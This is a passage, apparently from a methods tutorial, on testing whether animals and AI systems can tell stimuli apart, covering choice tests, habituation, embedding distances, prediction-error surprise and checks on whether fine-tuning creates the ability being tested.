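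Animals often have preferences before the experiment starts, and these can look like learning. In *Olfactory preference conditioning changes the reward value of reinforced and non-reinforced odors*, 12 rats preferred limonene to isoamyl acetate before any training. Suppose such rats choose limonene 70% of the time. If limonene earns the reward for every rat, the group scores 70% on the first day without having learned anything. If isoamyl acetate earns it, the same rats start at 30% and seem slow to learn. Experimenters can *counterbalance* the reward, so that limonene earns it for half the rats and isoamyl acetate for the other half. The average then starts at 50%, and a later rise reflects learning.

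Measuring the preference beforehand is useful but doesn't replace counterbalancing, because preferences change. Over eight days, the researchers gave the rats limonene with plain water and another odour, carvone, with sugar. Afterwards the 12 rats no longer preferred limonene to isoamyl acetate.

If an animal fails a trained choice, it may be unable to tell the stimuli apart. Or it may have settled on a bad rule, such as always going left, need more trials, or not be thirsty enough to work for the reward.

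### Acting or holding back

In a *go/no-go* test, the subject meets two stimuli, one at a time. It earns a reward by responding to one and has to withhold its response to the other. *Similar Odor Discrimination Behavior in Head-Restrained and Freely Moving Mice* used this method with mice whose heads were held still. Each odour lasted two seconds, and the researchers recorded licking to within 2 milliseconds, precisely enough to see when the responses to two odours begin to differ.

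The mice learned to tell amyl acetate from ethyl butyrate. They also learned to tell a mixture of 0.6% amyl acetate and 0.4% ethyl butyrate from one with those proportions reversed. Both mixtures contained both substances, so a mouse could not succeed just by detecting one of them. The mice did equally well whether or not a tone and a green light warned them a second before each odour.

A go/no-go test has no left or right, so the bias to check for is a preference for acting rather than a preference for one side. A mouse that licks on every trial gets every rewarded trial right and every unrewarded trial wrong, so the experimenter has to compare the rates of licking on the two kinds of trial. A mouse that licks on 95% of rewarded trials and 60% of unrewarded ones makes many mistakes, but it clearly tells the odours apart. The measure d′ separates this ability from the general readiness to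 lick. If the rates are equal, the mouse may be unable to smell the difference, or it may have no reason to hold back because a wrong lick has no penalty.

The response doesn't have to be deliberate. Kelber and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used electric shocks to train goldfish to discriminate between two coloured lights, and measured breathing rate as the response.

### Watching what the subject does anyway

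Some animals already respond differently to the stimuli, so they need no training. Several kinds of butterfly prefer blue and yellow to white and to every shade of grey. One species of hermit crab prefers a new shell in black, white or any grey to one in blue or yellow. Brown shrimps match their background, and expand their yellow pigment more in a tank surrounded by yellow paper than in one surrounded by any grey. Each of these results is evidence of colour vision, because a response to brightness alone could not explain it.

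Siniscalchi, d'Ingeo and colleagues (2017), in *Are dogs red–green colour blind?*, used dogs' tendency to look at moving things. They adapted a standard dot pattern for testing human colour vision, in which people with normal colour vision read the number 26 and people with the relevant kind of red–green colour-blindness read only the 2. The researchers animated a cat running among green dots, once in the reddish shades of the 2 and once in those of the 6. If dogs see colours as these colour-blind people do, they should notice the first cat and miss the second. Four colour-blind men who watched the animations saw only the first cat.

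Sixteen pet dogs then watched the animations. The researchers timed how long each dog looked and gave it a point for each sign of alertness, such as pricked ears or a lifted paw.

| Animation | Average looking time | Average alertness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat in the shades of the 2 | 1.50 seconds | 2.31 |
| Cat in the shades of the 6 | 0.63 seconds | 0.43 |
| Green dots with no cat (two versions) | 0.09 and 0.31 seconds | 0.25 and 0.31 |
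| Solid black cat | 1.87 seconds | 3.50 |

The dogs' weak response to the cat in the shades of the 6 is more informative than most null results, because the same dogs reacted to the same moving shape in other colours. This shows they were awake, interested in cats and able to make out a shape among the dots. Looking time is less reliable than the alertness score because its standard error was 0.35 seconds, more than half the average looking time.

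The cat in the shades of the 2 was also brighter than the other, at about 42 candelas per square metre against 38. To test whether the dogs had used brightness, Siniscalchi and colleagues showed nine of them grey versions of both cats. The dogs looked at these for only 0.55 and 0.66 seconds, not significantly longer than at grey dots with no cat. This makes brightness a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it. Candelas weight wavelengths as the human eye does, so a grey copy may not preserve the contrast a dog saw in the original.

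An untrained response lets researchers test many animals quickly and doesn't depend on the animals staying interested in food. But an animal may give no response to measure, and Siniscalchi and colleagues had to exclude four dogs that never looked at any of the stimuli. People can also influence the response, so owners had to stare at a fixed spot above the screen. The researchers excluded two more dogs whose owners had turned the dog's head towards the screen.

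The main weakness of a preference test is that an animal may show no preference even though it can tell the stimuli apart. In the rat study, 24 rats showed no significant preference between carvone and limonene before training. After eight days in which carvone came with sugar and limonene with water, they clearly preferred carvone, which they could not have done without telling the two apart.

A null result may also apply only to the response the experimenter chose to measure. Honeybees can find food by colour, but they seem to use a single type of receptor to judge which way something is moving, which makes that judgement colour-blind. Cuttlefish seem to ignore colour when they choose a body pattern to match coloured gravel. Similarly, a difference between inputs can affect one of an AI system's outputs and not another.

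### Letting interest fade and return

Animals tend to lose interest in something that keeps happening. In a *habituation test*, the experimenter repeats one stimulus until the subject's response fades, then presents a different one. If the response returns, the subject has noticed the change.

*Mice Lacking M1 and M3 Muscarinic Acetylcholine Receptors Have Impaired Odor Discrimination* (Chan, Singh and colleagues, 2017) used this method to find out which odours mice tell apart without training. The researchers first let each mouse get used to the cage and to a wooden block that smelled only of water. Then they put a scented block in the cage for two minutes at a time, with a minute between presentations, and measured how long the mouse kept its nose within a centimetre of it. The first three presentations used one odour and the fourth used another.

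Twenty-eight ordinary mice sniffed a block scented with ethyl heptanoate for an average of 9.5 seconds the first time and 2.4 seconds the third time. When ethyl octanoate, a molecule with one more carbon atom, replaced it, sniffing rose to 7.7 seconds. But with carvone, which comes in two mirror-image forms, sniffing of the first form fell from 10.7 to 3.5 seconds and remained low, at 3.4 seconds, when the other form replaced it.

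The carvone result also serves as a control for the other pair, because it shows that starting a fourth block doesn't by itself revive interest. However, the researchers diluted the odours equally as liquids, which doesn't guarantee equally strong smells. The mice might have reacted to ethyl octanoate because it smelled weaker or stronger than the odour before it.

An older experiment on toads had a control for the same kind of problem. Toads jump at coloured cards that resemble prey, but they stop after a while. According to Kelber and colleagues, Meng found in 1958 that a new colour made the toads jump again but a new shade of grey did not. If the toads had been reacting to a change in brightness, the new grey should also have made them jump, provided it changed the brightness at least as much as the new colour did. The equivalent control for the mice would be to present the original odour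 at a new strength.

Mice of another ordinary strain also failed the carvone sniffing test at first. Chan and colleagues then hid pieces of biscuit under paper soaked in one form of carvone and buried paper soaked in the other form elsewhere in the cage. After two days, with five searches a day, the mice passed. The training may have sharpened their sense of smell or given them a reason to care about a difference they could already smell. Either way, the first result did not show that mice cannot learn to tell the two forms apart.

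### Judging same or different

In a *same/different test*, the subject learns one response for pairs that match and another for pairs that don't. Once the subject has learned the rule, the experimenter can present any new pair and take the response as its judgement of whether the two match. The other trained methods need new training for every pair.

The hard part is teaching the subject the rule. *An Investigation of Oddity Concept Learning by Rats* (Bailey and Thomas, 1998) tested four rats on a closely related task. On each trial, a rat had three scented ping-pong balls, two with the same odour and one with a different one, and the correct choice was the odd one out. The rats worked through 60 problems with different odours, continuing with each until they reached 80% correct or had done 100 trials.

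Only the first trial of each problem tests whether a rat has learned the oddity rule, because after that it can remember which odour was rewarded. None of the rats reliably chose the odd ball on first trials, although one had two runs of success that were unlikely to be luck. But all four improved rapidly on the second and third trials, so they could evidently smell the difference between the odours and learn which one was correct, even though they had not mastered the rule. Someone who looked only at the first trials might have concluded that the rats couldn't tell the odours apart.

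### Giving an agent a choice

An AI agent that moves around can take the same choice tests as a rat. DeepMind built Psychlab for this purpose in 2018. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated arena where the agent collects rewarding objects and avoids harmful ones. The arena's library includes Y-mazes, in which the agent takes one of two arms, and 900 tasks inspired by animal experiments.

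Chance is harder to define in an arena than with two panels, because an agent that moves at random may reach neither arm before time runs out. Voudouris and colleagues therefore measure chance by running an agent that acts at random. In one task, this agent picked from nine actions and repeated each for about five steps. An experimenter should also record separately how often the agent being tested reaches the correct arm, the wrong arm and neither, because an agent that goes to the wrong arm half the time has at least learned to make a choice.

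One of the tasks copies the chamber in which a rat presses a lever for food. The agent has to press a button and then collect the reward that appears. The researchers trained two kinds of learning agent for two million steps each. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the other used Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings. The PPO agent never learned to press the button when it faced the full task from the start. A series of lessons that began with the agent in front of the button helped it solve some versions of the task, but it still did not do significantly better than an agent that acted at random. Dreamer-v3 beat the random agent with or without the lessons.

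Both agents received images of 64 by 64 pixels, so the button was in the PPO agent's input too. That agent may not have received the reward often enough to learn from it. Before testing colour discrimination, an experimenter should therefore check that the agent can learn the same task with an easy pair, such as black and white.

On the 900 tasks, Dreamer-v3 did better than chance on four of the ten levels, including the one with Y-mazes, while PPO was at or near chance on most levels. These scores are hard to interpret as evidence of discrimination because the agents had practised a third of the test. Each of 300 tasks came in three versions, and the agents trained on one version and were tested on all three. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 also played some of the tasks. The level about choosing between rewards of different sizes and numbers was difficult for both the agents and the children.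 Children of that age can presumably see which of two piles is larger, so a low score on this level is weak evidence that an agent can't.

A go/no-go version needs only one button and one stimulus at a time. For either test, the experimenter can counterbalance the reward by training two copies from the same saved weights and rewarding a different stimulus in each.

### Changes in output

An experimenter who can't train a system can change its input and see whether its output changes. This resembles watching an animal's untrained behaviour. With a game-playing agent such as NitroGen, the experimenter could change the colour of one object in a saved frame and compare the agent's joystick positions and button presses for the two versions. With a protein-structure predictor, the experimenter could replace one amino acid, line up the two predicted structures and measure how far the atoms have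 moved.

If the system is deterministic, any difference between its outputs for inputs A and B must come from the difference between the inputs. Some systems sample at random, so the same input gives slightly different outputs each time. With these systems, the experimenter has to run each input many times and check that the outputs for A and B differ from each other more than repeated outputs for A do.

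Identical responses to two stimuli are weak evidence that a system can't tell them apart. A game-playing agent may distinguish red enemies from blue ones and still press "jump" for both, because both are dangerous. It makes sense to test the agent in situations where the difference should affect what it does.

The probabilities behind an output can reveal more than the output itself. If an agent presses "jump" with a probability of 0.9 for the red enemy and 0.6 for the blue one, its most likely action is the same but its response clearly differs. Garrido and colleagues tried this with Qwen2-VL, a model that takes in video and replies in text. They showed it a possible and an impossible clip and asked which was impossible. They then compared the probabilities of the two answers:

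P = P("1") / (P("1") + P("2"))

The result was often close to 0.5, so the model had hardly any leaning that its written answer could have hidden.

### Distance between embeddings

The list of numbers that an image encoder produces from a picture is called an *embedding*. The experimenter can compare two pictures by measuring the distance between their embeddings. The straight-line distance between embeddings u and v is

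d(u, v) = √(Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²)

The distance between two embeddings means little by itself, because almost any change to a picture moves its embedding a little. The experimenter needs to compare it with the distances produced by changes that shouldn't matter, such as a small shift in position. One way to do this is a forced choice. The experimenter takes pictures of a blue card, a grey card and another blue card in a different position, then checks whether the third picture's embedding is closer to the first blue card's or the grey card's. Guessing scores 50%, as with two panels. The experimenter can also run a same/different test by setting a cut-off distance on one set of pairs and applying it to new ones.

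A distance test can miss a difference that the embedding clearly contains. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers. Changing a card from blue to grey raises only one of them, by 1, while moving the card changes each of the other 999 by 0.1. The colour change produces a distance of 1, and the move produces a distance of about 3.2. The encoder would seem much more sensitive to position, yet a program that read the one relevant number could identify the colour every time. A failure on a distance test is therefore a reason to look further, for example with an internal classifier.

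### Prediction error as surprise

Developmental psychologists show babies an event that seems impossible and measure whether the babies look at it longer than at an ordinary one. AI researchers have adapted this *violation-of-expectation* method to video models that predict what comes next, using the size of the prediction error in place of looking time.

This is how Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA. The model takes in a few frames and predicts an embedding of the frames that follow. The researchers then compute the embedding of what really followed and add up the differences:

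S = Σ |predictedᵢ − observedᵢ|

The measurement is repeated from successive starting points through each clip, and the results are averaged. A pair counts as correct if the average is higher for the impossible clip than for the possible one. Guessing would score 50%.

The pairing is essential because the effect is tiny. For clips that tested whether objects go on existing when out of sight, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. Errors within each group varied by more than this difference, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.016, so one could tell almost nothing from an error of 0.565 on a single clip. The clips in each matched pair differed only in the event, and the impossible clip's error was higher by 0.008 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The highest error at any moment worked better than the average for judging single clips.

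V-JEPA's best result was 98% on the IntPhys benchmark. It scored 66% on GRASP, another set of simulated clips, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed objects. Its scores also varied by type of event. On GRASP, five smaller versions of the model averaged 98% on whether unsupported objects fall, but did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity, collisions or objects that change colour. Untrained networks scored 58% on the falling objects, so those clips contained some cue to the answer that required no knowledge of physics. Without the untrained networks for comparison, a score of 58% could have been mistaken for a small success.

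The researchers also used whichever number of frames gave the model its best score on each kind of event in GRASP and InfLevel. This is a reasonable way to test whether the model can register a difference under any conditions, but it somewhat inflates the scores. Using the same number of frames throughout lowered V-JEPA's results only slightly.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Like the original benchmark, it uses groups of four clips. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is impossible with the obstacle but normal without it. A model whose error rises whenever the ball changes course, whether or not there is an obstacle, will get one pair right and the other wrong,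 and score 50%.

| Subject | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, which replies in text | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not tested in this study | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Even the low scores on the main set are inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. They ran the held-out set only once. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% on it, or 97 of 172 pairs, and guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. People did far better, even though their task was harder because they judged each clip by itself.

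The models may be able to distinguish possible from impossible events despite these results. Bordes and colleagues suggest that limited memory is an important reason for the low scores, because the models process only a short stretch of video at a time. If a ball disappears behind a wall for longer than that, a model may no longer have any information about it by the time it should reappear. Hristov and colleagues also found that V-JEPA 2's activations contained information about what was in the IntPhys 2 clips. Classifiers trained on those activations sorted the clips into four classes of visual appearance with about 98% accuracy.

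Prediction error also rises for ordinary events that are hard to foresee, such as a new object entering the picture. Comparing different kinds of change can help show what the error responds to. *LeWorldModel* (2026) tested a model of the same name in three simulated environments, either changing an object's colour or moving an object instantly to a random place. The model's error was consistently higher after the impossible move than in an unaltered run.

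*Two Actions from One State* (2026) repeated the comparison with LeWorldModel and a new model, Fork-JEPA, using 100 matched events in each environment. In a simple two-room environment, Fork-JEPA's error was 7.5 times as high for the impossible move as for the colour change. LeWorldModel's was only 1.3 times as high, so its error hardly separated the two events. In the other two environments, the ratios were 3.4 and 3.0 for Fork-JEPA, and 2.5 and 1.9 for LeWorldModel. To test whether a model registers colour, however, a researcher would compare its error on the colour change with its error on an unaltered run, which serves as the control.

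*Probing Where Surprise Happens* also checks whether the error is concentrated at the place and moment of the violation. An experimenter testing colour could likewise check whether the error rises where the colour changed.

Prediction error also allows a form of habituation test. In the experiment with colour changes and impossible moves, the researchers tracked how the error declined after each change as new frames entered the model's context. An experimenter could repeat a scene until the error settles, then change one property and see whether the error rises again. As with the toads, a change that shouldn't matter makes a good control. The test works only if the system has some memory of earlier inputs. A frozen encoder that handles one picture at a time gives the same output every time that picture is repeated, so its response cannot fade.

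### What each measure requires

The choice of measure often depends on how much access the experimenter has. A company may let outsiders send inputs and receive outputs but not see the probabilities or weights.

| Measure in an AI system | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained choice | Weights, or another way to train the system | The system may fail to learn the task for reasons unrelated to the stimuli |
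| Trained go/no-go | Weights, or another way to train the system | A strong tendency to act, or not to act, can hide discrimination |
| Untrained action or change in output | Inputs and outputs only | The same output may suit both stimuli |
| Change in the probability of an action or answer | Output probabilities | Irrelevant changes to the input can shift probabilities too |
| Distance between embeddings | Inputs and outputs for an encoder that returns embeddings; otherwise weights | Large irrelevant differences can swamp a small but consistent one |
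| Habituation | Inputs and outputs if the fading response is visible there; otherwise weights | It can't work on a system without memory |
| Trained same/different | Weights, or another way to train the system | The system may tell the stimuli apart but fail to learn the rule |
| Prediction error | Usually weights; inputs and outputs are enough if the system returns its predictions | Error also rises for possible events that are hard to predict |

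## Training the subject to respond to the difference

The same animal can fail a discrimination test after one kind of training and pass it after another. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the training gave the subject any reason to respond to the difference between two stimuli before concluding that it can't tell them apart.

### Bees and the missing wrong answer

Dyer and Garcia (2014), in *Color Difference and Memory Recall in Free-Flying Honeybees*, trained six bees to collect sugar solution from turquoise cards. The only alternatives were grey cards that matched the background, and the bees chose turquoise 95% of the time. In later tests without rewards, they chose turquoise 96% of the time when the other card was yellow, but 51% of the time, about chance, when it was a colour very similar to turquoise.

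Psychologists call this kind of training *absolute conditioning*, because the subject learns about the rewarded colour in isolation. In *differential conditioning*, a similar but unrewarded colour is also present. Dyer and Garcia next gave the same bees 60 choices between the two similar colours, with sugar solution on one and plain water on the other, which took three to five hours per bee. In a subsequent test with fresh cards, the bees chose correctly 82% of the time.

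In the first stage, a bee could get all the sugar by landing on anything that wasn't grey. The small difference mattered only in the second stage. But every bee went through the stages in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from extra practice.

Experiments with restrained bees make practice a less likely explanation. Researchers held each bee in a small metal tube, shone a coloured light and then gave it sugar solution, until it extended its tongue at the light alone. After ten rewarded presentations of blue, bees extended their tongues for white too. A second group had the same ten presentations of blue, alternating with ten unrewarded presentations of white, and learned to respond less to white. A third group, trained with unrewarded yellow instead of white, also responded less to white when tested, although they had not seen it in training. The yellow light seems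 to have made them more selective in general, and is unlikely to have created an ability to tell blue from white.

The restrained bees were still poor at telling similar colours apart. They didn't learn to distinguish yellow from green after seeing each colour ten times, although models of bee vision and experiments with free-flying bees suggest that bees can see the difference. Longer training might have helped, or bees may use colour less precisely when they feed than when they fly.

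An AI agent can fail for the same reason as the bees in the turquoise experiment. Suppose an agent earns a reward for walking to a blue card, and the other card is always grey. It may learn to approach any card with more blue in it than red, and then choose at random between two slightly different blues. If the blue card is the only card in training, the agent can earn every reward by walking to any card. To test a fine distinction, the experimenter has to train the agent with both similar colours present.

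### Mirror-image odours

Rats have given different results depending on whether they were rewarded for telling two odours apart. Linster and colleagues reported in 2001 that rats did not spontaneously distinguish the mirror-image forms of some odour molecules. In 2002 they reported that rats did distinguish such forms when the researchers rewarded only one of the two.

One explanation for why rats failed to distinguish some smells without training was based on activity in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells. The two forms of carvone activate different areas of a rat's bulb, while the two forms of terpinen-4-ol activate nearly identical areas. If these activity patterns determined which smells a rat can tell apart, the two forms of terpinen-4-ol should be harder to distinguish than those of carvone.

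McBride and Slotnick (2006), in *Discrimination between the Enantiomers of Carvone and of Terpinen-4-ol Odorants*, tested whether trained rats could tell apart the two mirror-image forms of each odorant. The rats did equally well on both pairs. After the researchers removed most of the areas of the olfactory bulb that these odours activate, the rats needed stronger odours to detect them, but they had little or no trouble telling the two forms apart at concentrations they could easily detect.

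This result is compatible with the spontaneous failures, because the maps might still predict which differences a rat notices without training. But it is evidence against the idea that a rat can't distinguish two odours whose maps look almost the same. Similarly, two inputs to a network can produce nearly identical activations, and training can still teach later layers to use the small difference.

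The amount of practice also matters. In *The effect of odor enrichment on olfactory acuity*, mice previously exposed to the odours of limonene and carvone were no better than other mice at telling each compound's mirror-image forms apart. They improved dramatically when the researchers allowed more than the usual number of trials at each concentration. At most new concentrations, their accuracy fell to about chance before recovering, so an experimenter who stopped testing at that point would have greatly underestimated their sense of smell.

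### Ways to train an AI system

The experimenter can test whatever response an AI system already makes, without further training. With models that answer in words, researchers call this *zero-shot* testing if the prompt contains no worked examples. Otherwise, the experimenter can add a small output layer and train only that, or continue training the existing weights on a new task, which is called *fine-tuning*. The experimenter can also train an agent by rewarding one of its choices.

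Recent comparisons of untrained and trained performance mostly use vision-language models, but the logic is the same for a system without language. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (2025), Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues showed Alibaba's Qwen2-VL model pictures of stacked blocks. The model had to judge whether a tower would fall, or whether removing one block from a pyramid would bring down others. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version performed at around chance. After fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures, it got 61% to 91% right on new stacks like those in its training, depending on the task and the number of blocks. People averaged 63% on the towers and 72% on the pyramids.

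The researchers scored the model's responses before training by the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Its written answers agreed with those probabilities, so phrasing alone doesn't explain the failure.

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards with worked examples, using a newer model, Qwen3-VL. The rewarded model received 1 for a correct judgement of a tower's stability, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer the scoring program couldn't read. It averaged 0.943 on new towers, while a model trained on correct answers averaged 0.969. Rewards worked nearly as well as examples here, which is encouraging for agents that can only learn by reward.

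Neither method produced a model that could reliably do related tasks. However, one of the failures was partly due to a habit, like that of a rat that always turns left. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues had rewarded a model for giving two numbers, one to move a block sideways and one to lift it. When a new task needed only the sideways number, the model often gave two anyway and scored 5.4 out of 20. Counting only the answers in the right form raised the score to 12.8, so the habit had hidden part of what the model had learned.

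### Which part of the system learned?

Training different parts of a system can help locate the cause of a failure. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL two questions about diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows. Guessing would score 50% on each. They then fine-tuned the model on 4,900 diagrams, once training only the language model and once training the vision encoder too.

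| Question | No fine-tuning | Language model trained, vision encoder frozen | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way does the arrow between A and B point? | 53.9% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
| Can you get from A to B by following the arrows? | 55.9% | 59.1% | 68.0% |

The encoder was frozen, so it produced the same output for each picture before and after training. That output must therefore have already contained information about the arrow's direction, but the original language model made little use of it. A possible reason is that the training data for such models rarely describes which way an arrow points. Yoshida and colleagues searched the training data of an older model, LLaVA 1.5, and found such descriptions in only 0.03% of one dataset and 0.10% of another.

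Performance at following a path improved much more when training could also change the encoder. The original encoder may have lost some of the necessary information, or kept it in a form that the language model couldn't easily learn to use.

The experimenter can also freeze everything except a small connecting network. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three vision encoders this way, training only the network between each frozen encoder and a frozen language model. The encoders ranked in the same order with a second language model. Repeating the comparison is useful because the score depends partly on how well the rest of the system uses the encoder's output.

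Freezing an encoder can make a task much harder. *VLM4VLA* (2026) trained vision-language models to control robots. Freezing one model's vision encoder cut its score on a robot benchmark from 46.75 to 25.5, even though training could still change 7.6 billion other parameters. The paper suggests that the original encoder was poorly suited to the images in robot tasks. Training the encoder makes sense when the aim is a good robot, but it changes the thing under test when the aim is to find out what the original encoder preserves.

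### Does training create the ability?

The main objection to trained tests is that training may create the ability the experimenter hopes to reveal. A large network can learn many distinctions if it gets enough examples.

Training can create abilities in people too. *Bilateral and unilateral odor processing and odor perception* describes an experiment with mirror-image odours that people could not at first tell apart. After smelling the odours repeatedly over about 12 days with one nostril closed, they could distinguish them with the open nostril but not with the one that had been closed. If they had only learned what to pay attention to, the training should have helped with either nostril, so it probably changed how the brain processed smells from the open one. In mice, learning that an odour predicts a reward strengthens the signals the odour sends into the brain, and the change can last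 for weeks.

The same can happen in a simple network. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a feature that the network did not learn in its original training, while preserving the features it already had. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the dimension of the input, whereas a network trained from scratch needs more examples as the number of features grows. Earlier training can therefore make a new ability easy to learn without having supplied it.

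Experiments on language models often suggest the opposite. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for mathematics, science or code mostly reused parts of the network that already contributed to those abilities. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually made small changes on top of existing abilities and rarely replaced them.

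So training may do either, and an experimenter can't assume which has happened in a particular test. Several checks help to narrow it down.

### Training an untrained network of the same design

The experimenter can build a second network of the same design with random weights and train it on the same examples for the same amount of training. If part of the original network is frozen, the same part of the random one should be frozen too. If the original learns much better, its earlier training contributed something useful. This could have been the distinction itself or something more general, such as edge detection.

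If the random network does equally well, the pass is no evidence that the original had learned the distinction. A system can learn a task even if its frozen part had learned nothing about it. *Incremental Learning Through Deep Adaptation* (2017) describes a network that learned to classify even though 10 million of its roughly 12 million parameters were random and stayed fixed. The 2 million trained parameters could combine the random outputs into useful features.

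But equal scores don't prove that the original lacked the ability, since the two networks may have reached them in different ways. In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, Lin (2024) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on a decision task from neuroscience and compared it with a version trained from scratch. The fine-tuned model relied heavily on what it had learned before, while the other developed mechanisms more specific to the task.

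### Shuffling the labels

A network may pass a trained test by memorising which pictures earn the reward, as the chimpanzees did with their 17 pairs. To check for this, the experimenter can assign the rewards at random, so that half the blue cards and half the grey cards earn one. Each picture keeps the same label throughout, but its colour no longer predicts the reward.

A copy of the network may still learn these random labels. A single output layer that receives an embedding of 1,000 numbers can fit any assignment of two labels to as many as 1,001 pictures, unless the embeddings line up in an unusual way. A high score on the training pictures is therefore very weak evidence that the network responds to the difference being tested.

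The important comparison is on new pictures. A network that has learned to use colour from the real labels will do well on new blue and grey cards. A network trained on shuffled labels should score about 50%, because nothing it has learned predicts the label of a new picture. If it scores clearly higher, the training and test sets may contain copies of the same picture. The experimenter can check for this by giving every shifted or compressed copy the label of its original. A single shuffle can also produce an unusual score by luck, so trying several is better.

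Success with the real labels and chance performance with shuffled ones suggest that the network learned a general rule. Shuffling guards against memorisation and leaks between the training and test sets, but the rule may still depend on a confound, such as brightness. The network may also have acquired the ability during this training, because a network that started with random weights could produce the same results.

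### Comparing the speed of learning

A system that already has an ability should need less training to display it than a system that has to learn it from nothing. Jain and colleagues tested this with small language models that wrote children's stories. They trained some models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. As a control, they trained another model on stories without twists. Finally, they trained all the models to write twists and counted how many of their stories contained one. The table compares the control with one of the models that had been fine-tuned to stop writing twists.

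| Steps of final training | Had learned twists before | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Before the final training, the two models seemed equally unable to write twists. After 3,000 steps, both wrote them in most stories. They differed only in how quickly they learned, so an experimenter should measure performance throughout training.

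Most of the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. If so, the difference between 56% and 31% could easily be luck. But all six models that had already learned twists were ahead of the control after 30 steps, although four of them had started ahead. Their prediction error on stories with twists also fell quickly to a level that the control models never reached.

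Experimenters usually don't have a second model that is known to lack the ability, but they can compare how quickly the same system learns the tested distinction and a *control distinction*, one of similar difficulty that it had no reason to learn before. For the game-playing agent, the control might be the difference between two faint textures that don't appear in any game. The agent should first practise choosing between black and white cards, so that the time it needs to learn the task isn't counted as time learning the distinction.

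If the agent learns to tell blue from grey much faster than it learns to tell the textures apart, it probably already processed colour in a useful way. This evidence is indirect, because the agent's earlier training may have given it general features that help more with colours than with textures. The two distinctions are also hard to match for difficulty. Giving both pairs the same average difference in pixel values helps, but one kind of difference may still be easier for a network to learn.

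Some differences take a chemical model much longer to learn than others. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in SMILES notation, where mirror-image forms may differ by only one character. *Difficulty in chirality recognition for Transformer architectures learning chemical structures from string* (Yoshikai, Nemoto and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained on such strings quickly learned parts of a molecule's structure. Learning to tell which mirror-image form a molecule had took especially long, and progress sometimes stalled. The difference was in the input from the start, so slow learning isn't evidence that a system never receives the relevant information.

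Developers who keep copies of a system saved during its original training can find out more directly when an ability appeared. Li, Yoshikai and colleagues (2026), in *From Syntax to Semantics*, examined copies of chemical models saved at short intervals during training to follow how the models learned to process mirror-image forms. An experimenter who receives only the finished system can't do this.

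### Limiting what training can change

An experimenter can make it less likely that training creates the ability being tested by restricting which weights can change. If the system passes with its encoder frozen, as Qwen3-VL did with the direction of arrows, the encoder's output already contained information about the difference, though training may still have created the ability to use it.

A failure under these limits is harder to interpret. The encoder may have discarded the difference, or the trained part may have been too simple to extract it. The experimenter can help decide between these explanations by making the trained part slightly larger, provided the random network is tested with a trained part of the same size.

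Another way to limit training is to use *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. Yoshida and colleagues used adapters of rank 4. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of that rank has 4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 weights, about 0.2% of the layer's 16.8 million.

A small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning seemed to replace a model's ability to count one letter with the ability to count another, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the original ability. The number of weights that changed is therefore a poor measure of how much the system learned. It is more useful to report which parts could change, how many examples the system received and how well the random network did under the same limits.

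### When to train

The choice between a trained and an untrained test depends on whether the question is which differences the system could be trained to use or which it uses now.

A company that wants to know whether its warehouse robot responds differently to red and green lights should test the robot as it is, because the robot will be used without further training. A developer deciding whether to publish an image encoder might worry that others could use it to identify people in photographs. Testing the encoder without training would understate that risk, because anyone who downloads it can train it. The developer should try both training a small output layer and full fine-tuning, with many examples. It doesn't much matter here whether training reveals the ability or creates it, since people could be identified either way. Comparing the encoder with a random network would still show whether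 publishing it makes identification easier.

The distinction matters more for a claim about what the original system had learned. To support such a claim, the experimenter needs a frozen encoder, or at least a result clearly better than the random network's, and should report the untrained result beside the trained one. It seems fair to say that Qwen3-VL received information about the arrows' direction but made little use of it until fine-tuning.

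An experimenter can't undo an animal's training, so the untrained test has to come first. The order doesn't matter for an AI system if the experimenter has a copy saved before training.

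## Turning choices into a threshold

An agent that picks a strong blue out of every shade of grey may still miss a faint one. The experimenter therefore repeats the test with differences of several sizes to find the *threshold*, the size at which performance reaches a stated level, such as 75% correct.

### Which differences to show

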